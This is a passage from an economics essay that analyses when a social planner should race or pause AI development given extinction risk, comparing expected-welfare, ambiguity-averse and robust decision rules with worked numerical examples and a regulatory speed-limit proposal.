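where the covariance is positive if the risk tends to be high when the benefits are large, as Jones expects. Suppose the risk is 2% if growth turns out to be 2%, and 10.4% if it turns out to be 18%. With mortality unchanged, the covariance lowers expected welfare by only 0.4 units, because fast growth adds so little at γ = 2. If the higher risk instead accompanies a death rate of zero, the loss is 7.3 units, about as much as spreading growth costs. With log utility and unchanged mortality, linking risk to growth in this way costs 8.4 units. If AI that people can control is also more productive, the covariance may be negative, which would favour racing.

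### Gaps compared with the choice of model

The next table gives the cutoff at three curvatures, both for a planner who sets every parameter to its mean and for one who averages welfare. Growth with AI is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. In the last two columns, the death rate is equally likely to be 0 or 1%.

| Curvature γ | Death rate stays at 1%: plug-in | Death rate stays at 1%: expected welfare | Mean death rate 0.5%: plug-in | Mean death rate 0.5%: expected welfare |
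|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 36% | 36% | 59% | 67% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 29% | 36% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 26.5% | 34% |

With mortality unchanged, moving γ from 1 to 2 lowers the plug-in cutoff by more than 31 points. At γ = 2, letting AI halve the death rate raises the cutoff by 24 points. Averaging welfare correctly changes it by two points in one case and seven in the other. Even two points can matter when the cutoff is low. At γ = 2, the growth gap removes almost 40% of the risk a planner would otherwise accept.

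Discounting also has large effects, and their direction depends on whether AI lowers mortality. When Jones puts more weight on the future by lowering ρ − b to −0.45%, the cutoff for a singularity at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality is unchanged, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. Two planners who care equally about future generations could therefore disagree about whether to race or pause because one expects AI to lengthen lives and the other doesn't.

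Other models show the same sensitivity to structure. The baseline verdict in *The Economics of p(doom)* is against AI that carries a lasting extinction risk. That verdict holds for a wide range of parameter values, and only unbounded utility overturns it. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and often finds high risks acceptable. The two analyses use different standards for what makes an outcome good, and no plausible spread of growth rates would reconcile their conclusions.

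Reporting a separate verdict for each disputed value of curvature and the discount rate is safer than averaging over them, because these values are partly value judgements and averaging welfare across them requires a common scale. Mudekereza (2025) notes in *Robust Social Planning* that a utility function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant leaves every choice the same. Setting the utility of death to zero fixes the constant but not the multiplier. Suppose the extinction risk is 20%, and a planner gives equal weight to γ = 1 and γ = 2. If the two utility functions are scaled so that an extra dollar today has the same value under both, racing beats pausing by 90 units at γ = 1 and loses by 51.7 at γ = 2, so the average favours racing. If they are instead scaled so that an extra dollar for someone twice as rich as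 today has the same value under both, the figures become a gain of 180 and a loss of 207, so the average favours pausing, even though no belief about AI has changed. Lower discount rates likewise produce larger totals, so the lowest rate can dominate an average simply because of the choice of units. In his simulations of safety spending, Jones keeps curvature and the discount factor fixed.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

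All of these calculations assume that the planner should maximize expected welfare. Critics of that assumption point out that the probabilities may be little better than guesses. Millner, Dietz and Heal raise this problem for climate change in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, where they note that knowledge of the impacts may be too poor to justify probabilistic beliefs. The objection is at least as strong for AI, since nobody has observed the launch of a superintelligence.

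Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Most people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both preferences, because it would have to be below one half to explain the bet on red and above one half to explain the bet on black.

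A simple rule that allows for such preferences is to judge each option by the worst probability the planner can't rule out. Suppose the extinction risk is somewhere between 1% and 9%. At γ = 2, with 10% growth and unchanged mortality, racing is worth 338.3 units at the lowest risk and 310.9 at the highest. A worst-case planner therefore pauses, even though a planner whose mean estimate of the risk is 4% would race.

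Planners can also give some weight to the best case. With a weight of α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best, racing is worth

α · 310.9 + (1 − α) · 338.3,

which exceeds 325 if α is below 0.48. This is the α-maxmin rule. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts it for a central planner because it needs only the range of possible probabilities, with no judgement about which are more likely. In this example, though, the rule gives the same verdict as a single risk of 1% + α · 8%. The planner has avoided choosing a probability but has had to choose α.

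The rule favours caution only if the status quo is known to be fairly safe. If the range of possibilities includes AI that brings neither extra growth nor longer lives, racing at even a 1% risk is worth at most 321.8 in the worst case, so a worst-case planner never races. But if pausing might itself carry a one-time extinction risk of more than 4.3%, the worst case under the pause is below 310.9, and the same planner races, assuming that the 9% already covers every danger under racing.

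### Ambiguity aversion as an extra gap

A less extreme approach is the smooth ambiguity model, which Millner and his co-authors apply to climate policy. The planner assigns probabilities to the possible risks, calculates expected welfare V for each, applies a concave function φ to V, and averages φ(V) rather than V. The concavity penalizes options whose value depends heavily on an unknown probability.

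This creates a negative Jensen gap for the one-time risk δ, which has none under expected welfare. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 8%, so the mean is 4.5% and racing has an expected welfare of 326.3. Let φ(V) be V^(1−η)/(1 − η), where a higher η means more aversion to ambiguity. Racing remains better until η reaches about 6. At that point, the uncertainty about δ is equivalent to losing 1.3 units of welfare. This switches the verdict only because the two options were so close.

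Climate models also suggest that the effect can be modest and can go either way. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, find that possible tipping points raise the optimal near-term carbon tax by up to 45%. Aversion to ambiguity about where the threshold lies could in principle strengthen or weaken that response, though in their simulations it raises the tax. Lemoine and Traeger (2016) find that this aversion raises the tax only slightly. They trace the increase to how much the policy changes the chance of crossing the threshold and how differently the policy performs before and after.

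The direction also depends on what is ambiguous. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes a model in which aversion to ambiguity about warming or its damage leads to larger emission cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of the cuts leads to smaller ones. It seems likely that AI is similar, and that ambiguity about the danger of a launch favours pausing while ambiguity about whether a pause would make the launch safer favours racing.

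### A speed limit with a guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, derive a rule that sounds like a worst-case alternative to expected welfare. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and it can't reverse the scaling. Both scaling up and the passage of time reveal information about the technology. The firm may learn more than the regulator, and its payoff is a convex function of society's payoff, either because it captures a large share of the gains or because it bears only part of the harm.

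That convexity is another source of Jensen gaps. Suppose a firm gets all the benefit of success but bears only half the harm of failure. A project equally likely to give society a gain of 10 or a loss of 12 is worth −1 to society on average, but +2 to the firm. The firm therefore takes gambles that society would refuse, even when both have the same beliefs.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that the regulator cap the scale of the technology at each date and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The firm can do anything below the cap without paying a tax. They prove that no other rule gives society a better guarantee across everything the firm might know or want. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can't do better than to choose the path directly, and the cap follows that path. If the firm knows more and chooses to go slower, society benefits too, because a firm that is more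 willing to gamble than society holds back only when that is good for society as well. The cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

The worst case here is taken over the firm's knowledge and preferences, not over the probability of catastrophe. The regulator starts with a probability that the technology is harmful and sets the cap to maximize society's expected payoff, so every issue about means, medians and curvature arises again in setting the cap. Gan studies a guarantee that covers a different unknown, the productivity of safety research.

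### Choosing one expert's belief

Mudekereza's challenge to averaging is more direct. He considers a planner who must act for people with different beliefs and preferences, and one of his examples is a policymaker who hears conflicting expert predictions about AI. The planner worries that every expert's model is somewhat wrong, and penalizes possible departures from those models according to their statistical distance. Without this worry, the planner's criterion reduces to the worst-case rule.

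He finds that a utilitarian planner who wants protection against wrong models always adopts one expert's belief and never averages it with the others. If two experts put the extinction risk at 1% and 10%, the planner would act on one of those figures, never on the 5.5% average. At γ = 2, with 10% growth and unchanged mortality, the planner would race at 1% and pause at 10%, so the verdict depends entirely on whose belief the planner adopts.

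This is partly because a planner of this type regards a mixture of two models as a "statistical artifact", with less support than either model alone. That is reasonable if the experts have detailed theories and the mixture corresponds to neither. It is less convincing if the planner doesn't know which expert is right, because 5.5% then describes the planner's own uncertainty.

The result also assumes that the planner must follow everyone's clear preference between policies only when their tastes agree on the outcomes involved. If the planner must follow such preferences for all policies, averaging becomes possible again when people have different tastes and their ranges of plausible beliefs overlap in the right way. Those ranges may not overlap at all for experts as far apart as the one who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 99% and the one who puts it near zero.

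### The reply from expected-utility theory

Defenders of expected utility argue that the alternatives have worse problems. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would consider absurd, such as letting sunk costs affect a decision or refusing free information.

A launch decision can produce the same aversion to information. Suppose exactly one of two safety methods works, nobody has any idea which, and the developers choose between them by tossing a fair coin. Before the toss, the chance of success is exactly 50%, whichever method works. A worst-case planner who follows Bostrom's life-expectancy rule, which accepts any risk below 97%, would launch. Once the planner learns how the coin landed, the chance that the chosen method works could be anything from 0 to 100%. The worst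 case is now certain failure, so the planner refuses. Since either result leads to refusal, the planner would prefer not to learn it. Someone who maximizes expected welfare and considers the two methods equally likely to work would launch whether or not they knew the result.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that such a planner still values information but also values commitment, and avoids the news so that a later reaction to it does not undo a good plan. In a comment on Al-Najjar and Weinstein's paper, the economist Klaus Nehring offers a different defence, arguing that the aim should be robustness rather than avoiding ambiguity, and that robust choices can legitimately depend on context in ways that break the usual rules of consistency. Such inconsistency could be a serious problem for a government that must justify its AI policy year after year.

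Any decision to race or pause assumes something about the probability of extinction, even if nobody states a number. At γ = 2, with 10% growth and unchanged mortality, anyone who pauses is acting as if the risk were above 4.9%, and anyone who races as if it were lower. Poor evidence is a reason to use a wide distribution, and the Jensen gaps show how that width changes expected welfare.

A planner who distrusts any single distribution can also check whether the verdict holds for every mean risk they consider reasonable. With γ = 2, uncertain growth and unchanged mortality, pausing is better for any mean above 3.0%, so planners who put the risk at 5% and 50% agree on pausing. If AI might either cut the death rate from 1% to 0 or leave it unchanged, racing is better for any mean below 36%. Planners who put the risk at 5% and 16% agree on racing in that case, but one who puts it at 50% does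 not.
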